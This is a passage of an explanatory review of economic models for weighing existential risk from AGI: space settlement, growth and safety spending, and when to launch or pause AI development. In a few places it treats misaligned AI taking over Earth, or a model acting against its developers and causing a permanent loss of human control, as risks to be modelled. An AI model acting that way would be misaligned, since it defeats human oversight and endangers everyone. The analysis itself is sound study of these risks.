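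This conclusion may not hold if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. If every century has the same value, Thorstad's action is worth 16 centuries. (One sentence in the paper gives 160, but its table and formula give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the action is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity probably won't survive that period anyway.

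Thorstad's argument implies that a successful AGI launch is worth an astronomical amount only if it also makes the following centuries very safe. Some people expect it to, because a powerful AI could manage all the other dangers. Thorstad mentions this idea but sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper, so his argument leaves open whether AGI would provide the safety that space settlement needs.

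Thorstad's tables also treat the risk as known. High risk reduces the value of the action he considers as much as they show only if the planner is almost certain that the risk is high. Suppose a planner is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century but gives a 1% chance that it will be 0.02%. With cubic growth, the action is worth 75 billion centuries at the lower risk, so its expected value is about 750 million centuries instead of 60 centuries.

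### Would settlement make humanity safer?

Several planets are safer than one if disasters strike them independently. Suppose each planet has a 10% chance of losing its whole population in a century. Three planets with independent risks have a 0.1% chance of all being lost in the same century, but the chance is still 10% if any disaster that kills everyone on one planet also kills everyone on the other two.

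Asteroids and supervolcanoes are the clearest examples of independent risks, but they make up a small part of total existential risk. Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of one in 10,000 for natural extinction risk over the next century and one in six for all existential risk. If those figures held in every century, eliminating natural risk would raise the value of the future by less than 0.1% if the population stayed constant and by about 0.25% if it grew cubically. A total utilitarian would therefore accept hardly any risk from AGI to eliminate natural risk.

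Most of the risk in Ord's total comes from human activity, especially engineered diseases and misaligned AI. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would be safe from an AI able to take over Earth, or that other planets would be out of reach for people who released a lethal disease on Earth. Tarsney also concludes that settlement gives limited protection from the largest risks. Thorstad adds that some writers expect settlement to increase danger, for example through war.

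Once a civilisation has spread over many light years, it might have years to prepare for a disaster coming from another star. On a much longer timescale, *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) finds that the expansion of the universe will carry everything outside our group of galaxies out of contact, so no disaster in one group could then reach another. But this protection would come long after the centuries in which AGI is supposed to be most dangerous.

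### How far could ships go?

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that launching probes to every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that lands, copies itself and builds whatever comes next. Launchers at home would accelerate the probe, so it would need fuel only to slow down. A question on the forum LessWrong, *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours?*, quotes how many galaxies are reachable at each speed.

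| Speed, as a share of light speed | Engine for slowing down | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.13 billion |

The 30-gram machine is the most speculative part. Armstrong and Sandberg also cite a conservative 1980 design that weighs 500 tonnes, which would need about 17 million times the launch mass at the same speed and with the same engine. Tarsney's slower ships avoid some of these demands. He also warns that gas and dust may limit speeds within the galaxy.

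Cosmic expansion limits how much of space could ever be settled. The space between distant galaxies is growing so quickly that even light leaving Earth today will never reach anything now more than 16.6 billion light years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region inside that limit the "affectable universe". *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, roughly 3% of those in the observable universe.

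The reachable region shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, according to Ord's *The precipice* (2020), so waiting a century loses one part in 50 million. Adding this loss to Bostrom's calculation lowers his exchange rate only from 10 million years per percentage point to about 8.3 million. Better engines could easily make up for the loss. Going from 50% to 80% of light speed multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by 6.6, while a million years of delay reduces it by 0.02%.

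### Doubts about settlement and about the sums

Even if settling space is technically feasible, people may not do it. Thorstad notes that the best projections show the population falling, and that cubic growth would require people to keep expanding in every direction for many centuries. If risk is high, the growth would also have to start soon to matter much. Tarsney thinks settlement is likely if humanity survives, but considers any guess about the motives of people so far in the future speculative.

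The absence of alien visitors is also some evidence about humanity's prospects. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in millions of galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now. If intelligent life is extremely rare, their absence is unsurprising and therefore weak evidence. If intelligent life is common, something must usually destroy civilisations or keep them at home, and the same may happen to humans.

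Doubts about whether AGI would lead to space settlement barely change the choice between building it now and never building it. Even if successful AGI has only a 1% chance of leading to settlement, Tarsney's population figures still put the cut-off for acceptable extinction risk above 99.99999%. These doubts matter much more if humanity might also settle space without AGI, because the answer then depends on the ratio between the probabilities of settlement with and without AGI, both of which are uncertain.

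Tarsney finds a similar insensitivity in his charity example. He assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance of settlement and, if settlement happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the annual hazard is below one in a million. These chances are enough to make preventing extinction at least 47 times as valuable as public health. Adding small chances of faster ships and simulated minds raises the figure to at least 160 billion. He worries that the result may rest on assumptions whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. One reviewer of the paper would have given some of these assumptions a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

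Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this style of reasoning "Pascalian fanaticism". He compares it to handing a wallet to an unarmed mugger who promises to return with a fortune. If the promised fortune is large enough, the expected value is favourable however unlikely the mugger is to keep the promise. Naudé says that using expected utility properly requires either a ceiling on utility or a rule for ignoring very small probabilities.

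Ignoring small probabilities does little to make the now-or-never planner cautious. A planner who disregards any chance below one in a thousand would still accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a settled galaxy. A ceiling on the total value of humanity's future makes the planner much more cautious. The planner would accept at most a 50% risk if a future on Earth would already provide half of the maximum value, and at most a 14% risk if it would provide six-sevenths.

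The ceiling is hard to choose. For consumption, the value of a statistical life gives some idea of how close people already are to the maximum. People make no comparable choices that would show how much a trillionth person adds when billions already exist, so a planner could set the ceiling to justify almost any answer.

Uncertainty about ethics raises the same problem. Tarsney points out that if a planner averages over moral theories, even a small credence in total utilitarianism may determine the planner's choice, because that theory assigns such enormous value to space. The moral parliament that Bostrom favours would limit this influence, since a theory's share of the votes depends on its plausibility rather than the size of the values it assigns.

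## Does technological growth raise or lower the total risk?

The planner in Jones's one-time gamble can reject AGI and face no risk of extinction afterwards. But if nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already threaten humanity, a society that stops developing technology remains exposed to those risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth may then lower the total risk, because it brings protective technologies sooner and makes people rich enough to spend more on safety.

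### Safety as a luxury

The idea that richer people buy more safety comes from health economics. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) explain why health takes a growing share of spending in the United States. As people get richer, a third car or another television adds little to their enjoyment of a year, but an extra year of life keeps its value, so they spend a larger share of their income on health. They project that this share will reach 33% by the middle of this century.

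In *Life and Growth*, Jones asks whether a society with these preferences should keep growing. His simplest version is a game of Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research, which raises its consumption by a proportion g with probability 1 − π and kills it with probability π. Research is worth the risk, approximately, as long as

g > π/(1 − π) × v(c)

where v(c) is again the value of life in multiples of consumption. With a 2% gain and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, research stops once v reaches 20. If v is 6 today, a society with γ = 2 gets there when its consumption has tripled, and one with log utility when consumption has risen 1.2-million-fold. In Jones's case with γ below 1, v never rises, so research can continue for ever.

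Jones's fuller model also lets researchers work on saving lives, through anything from new drugs to airbags. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough, the planner keeps moving workers and scientists into life-saving. In one example, consumption growth slows from 4% a year to 1% but never stops. Growth in total output doesn't slow, because life-saving goods count as output too.

### A risk that rises and then falls

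The deaths in Jones's fuller model are ordinary ones, and consumption does nothing to cause them. In his 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner considers disasters that would end humanity and assumes that consumption makes them more likely. The hazard rate is

m = m̃ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is the world's total consumption, m̃ sets the overall level of danger, and H is the world's total output of safety goods, such as pollution control, secure laboratories and nuclear treaties. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%.

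The hazard depends on the size of the economy because the formula uses total consumption (C) and total safety output (H). Doubling both multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−β). If ε is below β, the hazard falls as the economy grows, even when society always devotes the same share of its effort to safety. If ε is 1.2 and β is 1, each doubling raises the hazard by 15%. But society can still reduce the hazard in that case by shifting enough effort towards safety. For example, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety output would cut it by 43%.

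Aschenbrenner's planner divides workers between safety and consumption in the ratio

safety workers / consumption workers = βmV / (1 − εmV)

where V is the value of the remaining future in multiples of a year's consumption. Suppose a year of life is worth six years' consumption and the discount rate is 2%, so that V is roughly 300. With the same ε and β, a hazard of 0.01% a year justifies putting 3% of workers into safety, and a hazard of 0.1% justifies about 30%. Wealth has a similar effect. If consumption doubles and γ is 2, V more than doubles, and the hazard of 0.01% now justifies nearly 7%.

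At first, people are poor and the hazard is low, so nearly everyone works on consumption and the hazard climbs. As the danger and the value of the future rise, the planner moves more people into safety. Eventually safety output outgrows consumption by enough to bring the hazard down. The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the curve that some economists have proposed for pollution and income. This doesn't require special concern for distant generations, since Aschenbrenner assumes a planner who is impatient and indifferent to population growth.

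The shift can fail if ε is too far above β. Imagine that consumption per person stands still and all further progress goes into safety. If population grows at rate n and safety output per person at rate g, the hazard grows at

εn − β(n + g)

and falls only if ε/β is less than 1 + g/n. With 1% population growth and 2% growth in safety output per person, ε must be less than three times β. If the returns to research diminish rapidly, g is small and the limit is much tighter. Above the limit, catastrophe is certain in the long run unless people keep getting poorer. History offers no record of human extinctions from which to estimate ε or β.

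Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that today's danger is temporary, but he has several objections. The first is that the worst risks, such as rogue AI and engineered diseases, come mainly from advances in technology, while consumption drives climate change, so a result proved for consumption may not hold for technology.

Thorstad also objects that safety research can be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids could save humanity, but leading writers on existential risk advise against developing it, because people might use it to send an asteroid towards Earth. Finally, he doubts that real societies would spend as much on safety as the planner would, since every country gains from safety that others pay for.

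### Why going faster can be safer

In the later paper with Trammell, the hazard depends on technology. The equations here come from the December 2024 version. The December 2025 version, revised in January 2026, is about which growth rate minimises the total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with pure state risk and no safety policy. Each level of technology A has its own yearly hazard m(A), and humanity passes through the levels in a fixed order. The total hazard is

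∫ m(A) × (years spent per unit of A) dA

and the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−total hazard). Moving through a dangerous range twice as fast halves the risk it contributes. The yearly risk may rise for a while, because humanity reaches the worst levels sooner, but it also leaves them sooner.

If technology stagnates and the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has an even chance of surviving about 700 years and no chance of surviving forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

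This argument gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference to its probability. So Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner. Technology now sets the highest possible consumption, A, of which the planner allows a share x and gives up the rest through bans or spending on safety. The hazard is

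m = m̄ × A^α × x^β

where m̄ sets the overall scale. New technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. They assume that β exceeds α, so a society that held consumption constant and put all further gains into safety would become safer.

Once safety measures are in force, the planner tightens them until the last 1% of consumption is worth as much as the risk it creates:

C^(1−γ) = β × m × W

Here W is the expected welfare of the whole future. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as people get richer while W approaches a ceiling, so the hazard must fall towards zero. If γ is below 1, the two sides grow together and the hazard settles at a positive level, which makes catastrophe eventually certain. With log utility, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so its sum over time is infinite and catastrophe is still certain. Long-run survival therefore requires γ above 1, the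 same condition that makes Jones's planner wary of AGI.

Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. With γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 2% and technology growing at 2% a year, the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. It rises for another 25 years to a peak of roughly 0.18%, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

After the peak, the hazard falls slowly. The long-run formula gives a decline of 0.4% a year, and at that rate halving the hazard takes more than 170 years. Over nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Consumption growth slows to 0.8% a year. Some of the parameters were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are not forecasts.

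Now suppose technology leaps forward by ten years today. Humanity skips a decade in which the hazard would have risen from 0.1% by 2% a year, which removes

0.001 × (exp(0.2) − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 0.011

from the total hazard. The chance of survival rises from 65% to 65.7%. Permanently doubling the growth rate would do much more. It would at least halve the total hazard and so raise the chance of survival to 81% or higher. Expecting faster growth also makes the future more valuable, which can lead the planner to tighten safety measures before the growth arrives.

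This version answers Thorstad's first objection because technology now drives the hazard directly. His second objection is to the assumption that β exceeds α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that if safety measures can't keep up with new dangers at any constant level of consumption, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. They assume that safety measures can keep up but do not show it.

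### Danger from progress itself

Transition risk comes from developing new technology, as in the Russian roulette game. Existing technology might be almost perfectly safe while all the danger comes from the next experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this risk by making the yearly hazard proportional to (speed of progress)^ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent on each advance.

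If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel, so each experiment is equally dangerous whether people run it this year or next. If ζ is above 1, hurrying adds danger, perhaps because researchers start a second experiment before they have learned from the first. The planner's response changes the result, because a higher hazard justifies stricter safety measures. The table shows how a brief doubling of speed changes the risk from a given amount of progress. The last column applies once safety measures are in force and is calculated from the paper's formulas with β = 2 and γ = 1.5.

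| ζ | Risk multiplied by, with no change in policy | Risk multiplied by, with the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.62 |

The last column depends on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are operating, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They warn that faster progress could raise or lower transition risk even with the best policy.

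A society that stops for good avoids the danger of all the later experiments, which it would still run if it only slowed down.

### The safest growth rate

If both kinds of risk exist, some growth rate minimises the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business blog 2PM, they explain that the safest rate can be finite if faster growth makes each advance more dangerous, but is above zero if there is any state risk.

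A simplified calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows what sets the rate. Let existing technology carry a constant hazard of s a year, and let progress at rate g add a hazard of kg^ζ. Technology takes log 2/g years to double, so the total hazard per doubling is

(log 2 / g) × (s + kg^ζ)

If ζ is above 1, this is lowest when

g* = [s / ((ζ − 1)k)]^(1/ζ)

If the state hazard is 0.1% a year and the transition hazard is 0.025% a year at today's 2% growth, then with ζ = 2, total risk is lowest at 4% growth.

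| Growth rate | Risk per doubling, ζ = 1 | Risk per doubling, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 4% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 1.1% | 12.4% |

Raising growth from 2% to 4% lowers the risk in both columns. Raising it from 4% to the 30% that Growiec and Prettner consider possible after an AI takeover lowers the risk further if ζ is 1 but more than triples it if ζ is 2. Telling these cases apart would require evidence from growth far faster than any country has experienced.

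The safest growth rate also depends on how dangerous existing technology is compared with new technology. If the transition hazard at 2% growth were 0.4% a year, the safest rate with ζ = 2 would be 1%, and the world would already be growing faster than that.

### When policy is poor

The results with a planner assume that society chooses safety measures well and that growth speeds up every relevant technology equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is disastrous because it does not make safety improve any faster.

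With numbers added, the example works as follows. The hazard is 0.1% a year today. Laws and safety tools improve at a fixed pace, so that in 100 years they will make any given technology a quarter as dangerous. Technology itself becomes more dangerous in proportion to (1 + t/100)^k, where t is the number of years from now and a higher k means faster progress. The yearly hazard is

m(t) = 0.001 × (1 + t/100)^(k−2)

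which adds up to 0.1/(1 − k) if k is below 1.

| k | Danger of technology in 100 years, before safety measures (today = 1) | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 37% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0% |

Raising k from 0.5 to 1 reduces the chance of permanent survival to zero, but the chance of surviving the next 1,000 years falls only from 87% to 79%. Acceleration still raises the risk over both periods, because people reach more dangerous technologies before the protection against them is ready.

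Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing technology can lower the total risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. There are reasons to expect such a failure. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they consider the estimate far too low because it leaves out the cost of regulation and efforts aimed at smaller disasters. Leigh argues that companies and governments capture the gains from more powerful technology, while most of the benefit of safety goes to rivals, other countries and future generations.

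Competition can increase the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their effort between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, firms race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom once AGI arrives, depending on the size of the market.

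The growth argument is not a case against regulation, because in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They leave open whether safety rules should ever reduce consumption much in practice, but say their paper gives no reason to think the rules shouldn't.

### Is AI's danger tied to time or to progress?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to a company developing advanced AI. A model in use could act against its developers' intentions in any month, which is state risk. Training a stronger model creates transition risk, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Gan assumes that transition risk depends on how far capability advances, not how fast (ζ = 1). Slower development then leaves transition risk unchanged and adds months of state risk.

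On those terms alone, slowing AI would make it more dangerous. The case for slowing depends on what people learn in the extra time. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later AI system. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance is 8% if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same path of development. This figure assumes the lowest research productivity at which the policy meets its safety limit and deadline.

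Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for acceleration assumes that protection speeds up along with everything else. AI that automated all research could speed up protection, since it would also work on safety. If safety depends on months of testing, or on slow institutions such as legislatures and treaties, AI progress looks more like their example with the fixed timetable.

The Kuznets curve also depends on society staying in control long enough to respond. Richer people can tighten pollution rules as the damage grows, but a single failed launch of AGI would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Growiec and Prettner add that if an AI's values are fixed before anyone recognises the growing danger, the safety effort may never happen.

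A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* also argues that the argument may fail if today's risk is low and AGI creates a very high peak. Suppose the hazard is now 0.01% a year and reaching permanent safety through AGI carries a 50% risk of extinction. Staying at today's hazard would give humanity a 90% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years, and the accumulated risk would take about 7,000 years to reach 50%. Only a planner who cared about much longer periods would choose to develop AGI for the sake of survival. The commenter suggests lowering the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

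If humanity is going to build AGI anyway, delaying it lowers the total risk only if the safety gained outweighs the danger from other sources in the meantime. Suppose AGI carries a one-time extinction risk of 10% and would remove all other dangers if it succeeded. Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risk this century works out at about 0.18% a year. Even if none of that risk came from AI, a year's delay would improve humanity's chance of survival as long as it cut AGI's risk by more than about 0.16 percentage points, so a reduction from 10% to 9.8% would be enough. If people learned nothing about safety during that year, the delay would only prolong the other dangers.

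## When is it worth waiting for safer AI?

Most of the cut-offs so far come from a choice between launching AGI now and never launching it. A planner who can also launch later has to decide whether another year of safety research would reduce the danger enough to make up for what people lose while they wait.

### The rule for stopping

Bostrom's basic timing model treats the launch of AGI as a single event. Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate of m₀. If it succeeds, they die at the much lower rate m₁ and live for another 1/m₁ years on average. If it fails, which has probability P, everyone dies. Safety research lowers P at a rate of k a year.

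Suppose the planner postpones the launch by one year. Each person gets that year of ordinary life. Research also cuts the launch risk by kP, which is worth kP/m₁ years of life. Against this, each person has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch and losing the long life that would have followed a success. The gains and the loss balance when

1 + kP/m₁ = m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

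P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

If the risk is already below P*, the planner launches immediately.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, based on the same lifespans he used to calculate the 97% threshold for choosing between launching now and never launching. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is 0.105 and P* is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far. In the model, 21% of the people alive today die during the wait, but waiting raises a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50% to 64%, and life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

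Binder's earlier model has the same structure, but its planner cares only whether humanity survives. Ordinary deaths therefore don't affect the decision, and the only reason to hurry is the risk of extinction from causes other than AI. If that risk is s a year, the rule becomes P* = s/(k + s). With s at 0.1% and the same 10% yearly progress, this planner launches once the risk from AI falls to 0.9%, which takes 38 years if it starts at 50%.

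Bostrom's choice of 1/40 for m₀ overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. It means that 2.5% of people die each year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, while the model applies the same death rate every year. This affects the answer because the rule depends on the death rate around the time of launch. With a rate of 1%, which allows for some ageing, the planner launches at a risk of 8%, after 17 years instead of nine. The correction is smaller when safety improves quickly. If it improves at 50% a year, the wait rises from 3.9 years to 5.2.

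### Why both fast and slow progress favour an early launch

Bostrom calculates the best delay for a range of starting risks and rates of progress, with no discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 58 years |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
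| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, his table repeats the 14 years from the 80% column. His formula gives 31.)

When safety progress is very slow, more people die during another year of waiting than the added safety is expected to save, so the planner launches AGI immediately, even if the risk of extinction is 80%. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes too small to justify waiting longer. The longest delays occur at rates between these extremes. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a maximum wait of about 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

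### Discounting and better lives

The next table shows how Bostrom's other assumptions change the delay when the starting risk is 50%. The last column adds his middle value for risk aversion over years of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good after AGI | The same, with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | 29 years | Now | 4.4 years |
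| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting on its own lengthens the wait, because it shrinks the value of a 1,400-year life much more than the value of the next few decades. If life after AGI is also better, discounting can shorten the wait, because each year of delay postpones the improvement. If life becomes twice as good and progress is 10%, a 3% discount rate shortens the wait from 9.2 years to 6.7.

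Making life after AGI better has a limited effect on P*. With 3% discounting and 10% progress, P* cannot exceed 34% however good that life becomes, so a planner facing a 50% risk would still wait 3.6 years even if the outcome were infinitely good. In a now-or-never choice, the same planner would accept any risk short of certain death. The two cases differ because a planner who waits still has a good chance of getting that outcome, and the main concern becomes surviving to reach it.

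### What happens to Jones's cut-offs

The same reasoning applies to Jones's one-time gamble. The first two rows below come from adding a launch date to his formula, with γ = 2, and do not appear in his paper. In every row the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| What the planner counts | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Risk at the best launch date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year (Jones) | 4.9% | 0.7% | 41 years |
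| The same growth and halved mortality (Jones) | 29% | 4.8% | 22 years |
| Longer lives for people alive today (Bostrom) | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Humanity's survival, with 0.1% yearly background risk (Binder) | Just under 100% | 0.9% | 38 years |

All four planners wait until the risk is at most about a fifth of what they would accept if the choice were now or never. Even if the risk were already 3%, below the 4.9% cut-off, Jones's planner would do better to wait about eight years, until the risk fell to 1.3%. This assumes that research makes progress during the delay and that the planner can still launch afterwards.

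Houlden extends Jones's running-time model by letting the planner choose how long to pause before running the AI. The yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% or 20% for each year of pause. At the slower rate, a five-year pause lowers it to 0.6% and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. Houlden finds pauses most worthwhile when γ or the discount rate is low. Jones's stopping rule suggests why γ matters. With AI growth of 30% a year and a yearly risk of 1%, a planner with γ = 2 runs the AI for about five years and accepts a total risk of 5%. A planner with log utility (γ = 1) runs it for 80 years and accepts a total risk of 55%, so pausing first can remove far more risk. The exact pause lengths in Houlden's original table are unreliable because of a coding error he later reported.

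### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to progress quickly just after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects slower gains later, once they have solved the easier problems. One of his scenarios starts on the day AGI becomes available. The last column is calculated from his rates.

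| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end, from a start of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Fourth | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. The 1.3-year pause ends exactly when safety progress slows from 25% a year to 5%. The best pause usually ends at the end of a stage like this, so these results depend heavily on the stage lengths, which Bostrom chose for illustration.

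Bostrom then lets the planner speed up the work that leads to AGI. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk of launching today would be 50%, and safety improves by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan in the model is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The planner launches at a risk of 26% instead of 16%, but gets AGI ten years sooner.

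The advice to hurry depends on the pause that follows. Without a pause, the hurried launch carries a 50% risk, compared with 30% for an AGI launched on the original schedule. Bostrom thinks the leading developer could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but he estimates current leads at a few months. That might cover the first stage of the pause but little of the second.

The best length of pause also depends on ordinary mortality. If death rates fell to their post-AGI level as soon as AGI was available, before it was launched, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it would be about 15 years.

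The planner may also learn during the pause how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, the risk on the day AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner does better by responding to the results than by fixing a launch date, because good results allow an early launch and bad ones justify more work. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the third stage, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

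### How a pause can go wrong

All these models let the planner choose a launch date. Real governments and companies don't have that control, and Bostrom lists many ways in which an attempt to pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early could use up public patience before the period when a pause would help most. Rules could add paperwork without improving safety. Development could move to less careful countries, or into military programmes if the pause exempts national security. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a system of control that is itself dangerous.

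A pause might also never end. When the launch date arrives, another short delay always seems attractive, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. This could happen even if everyone is consistent, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of leaders will have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. For these reasons he prefers a short voluntary pause by the leading developer, which expires when others catch up, to a government moratorium or an international ban. He also allows that rival countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

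Another item on the list is a "compute overhang". If chips keep improving while AI development is paused, progress could be explosive when development resumes. Gan shows that an overhang can either raise or lower the risk. In one of his cases, safety research achieves nothing, yet a 12-month pause at the start of the most dangerous period of development still lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. This is because the developer resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels of capability. The result assumes that faster progress doesn't make each advance more dangerous.

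### Starting small

A developer can also deploy a technology gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), study the pace of adoption while society is still learning about a technology's harms. The case for caution is strongest when mistakes are irreversible.

In a made-up example, a technology brings a gain of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 30 a year if it is harmful. It has a 20% chance of being harmful, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Full adoption has an expected gain of 2 a year, worth 42 in total at a 5% discount rate, so it is better than never adopting the technology. But if a year's wait would reveal whether the technology is harmful, waiting is worth 160. If people can find out only by using it, and a year's use at a tenth of full scale is enough, that trial is worth 148. In both cases, full adoption today is worse than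 the alternative, even though its expected value is positive.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. In the model, a regulator faces a company that may know more than it does and cares less about harm to society. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may have scaled up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence comes in. The company can move as slowly as it likes below the cap without penalty.

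They prove that no policy offers a better guarantee than the speed limit in the worst case, whatever the company might know. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't improve on its own preferred path. If the company has private information and goes slower than the limit, it does so because bad news may be coming. Society has even more to lose from that news, so it also gains from the company's caution. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy that both has this guarantee and would never later be one the regulator wanted to replace.

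The proof covers companies that underweight harm, but it assumes they still lose something when society does. A company that could profit from a harmful technology would have no reason to slow down voluntarily. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the technology has advanced and enforce the cap. The theorem gives no figure for the speed limit, which depends on how fast people learn and how much danger they can remove in the meantime.

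### If nobody knows how well safety research works

Gan asks what a regulator can promise when the productivity of safety research is unknown. In the model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable AI, and safety research. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe (a permanent loss of human control) below a ceiling. It also wants each stage of development to arrive no more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

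The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Project judges that the transition would take 18 months at full speed, with the 75% chance of catastrophe mentioned earlier. It also judges that a system of outside risk assessments could cut that chance to about 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. On this assumption, a month of research at the company's usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. He notes that nobody has measured the true figure.

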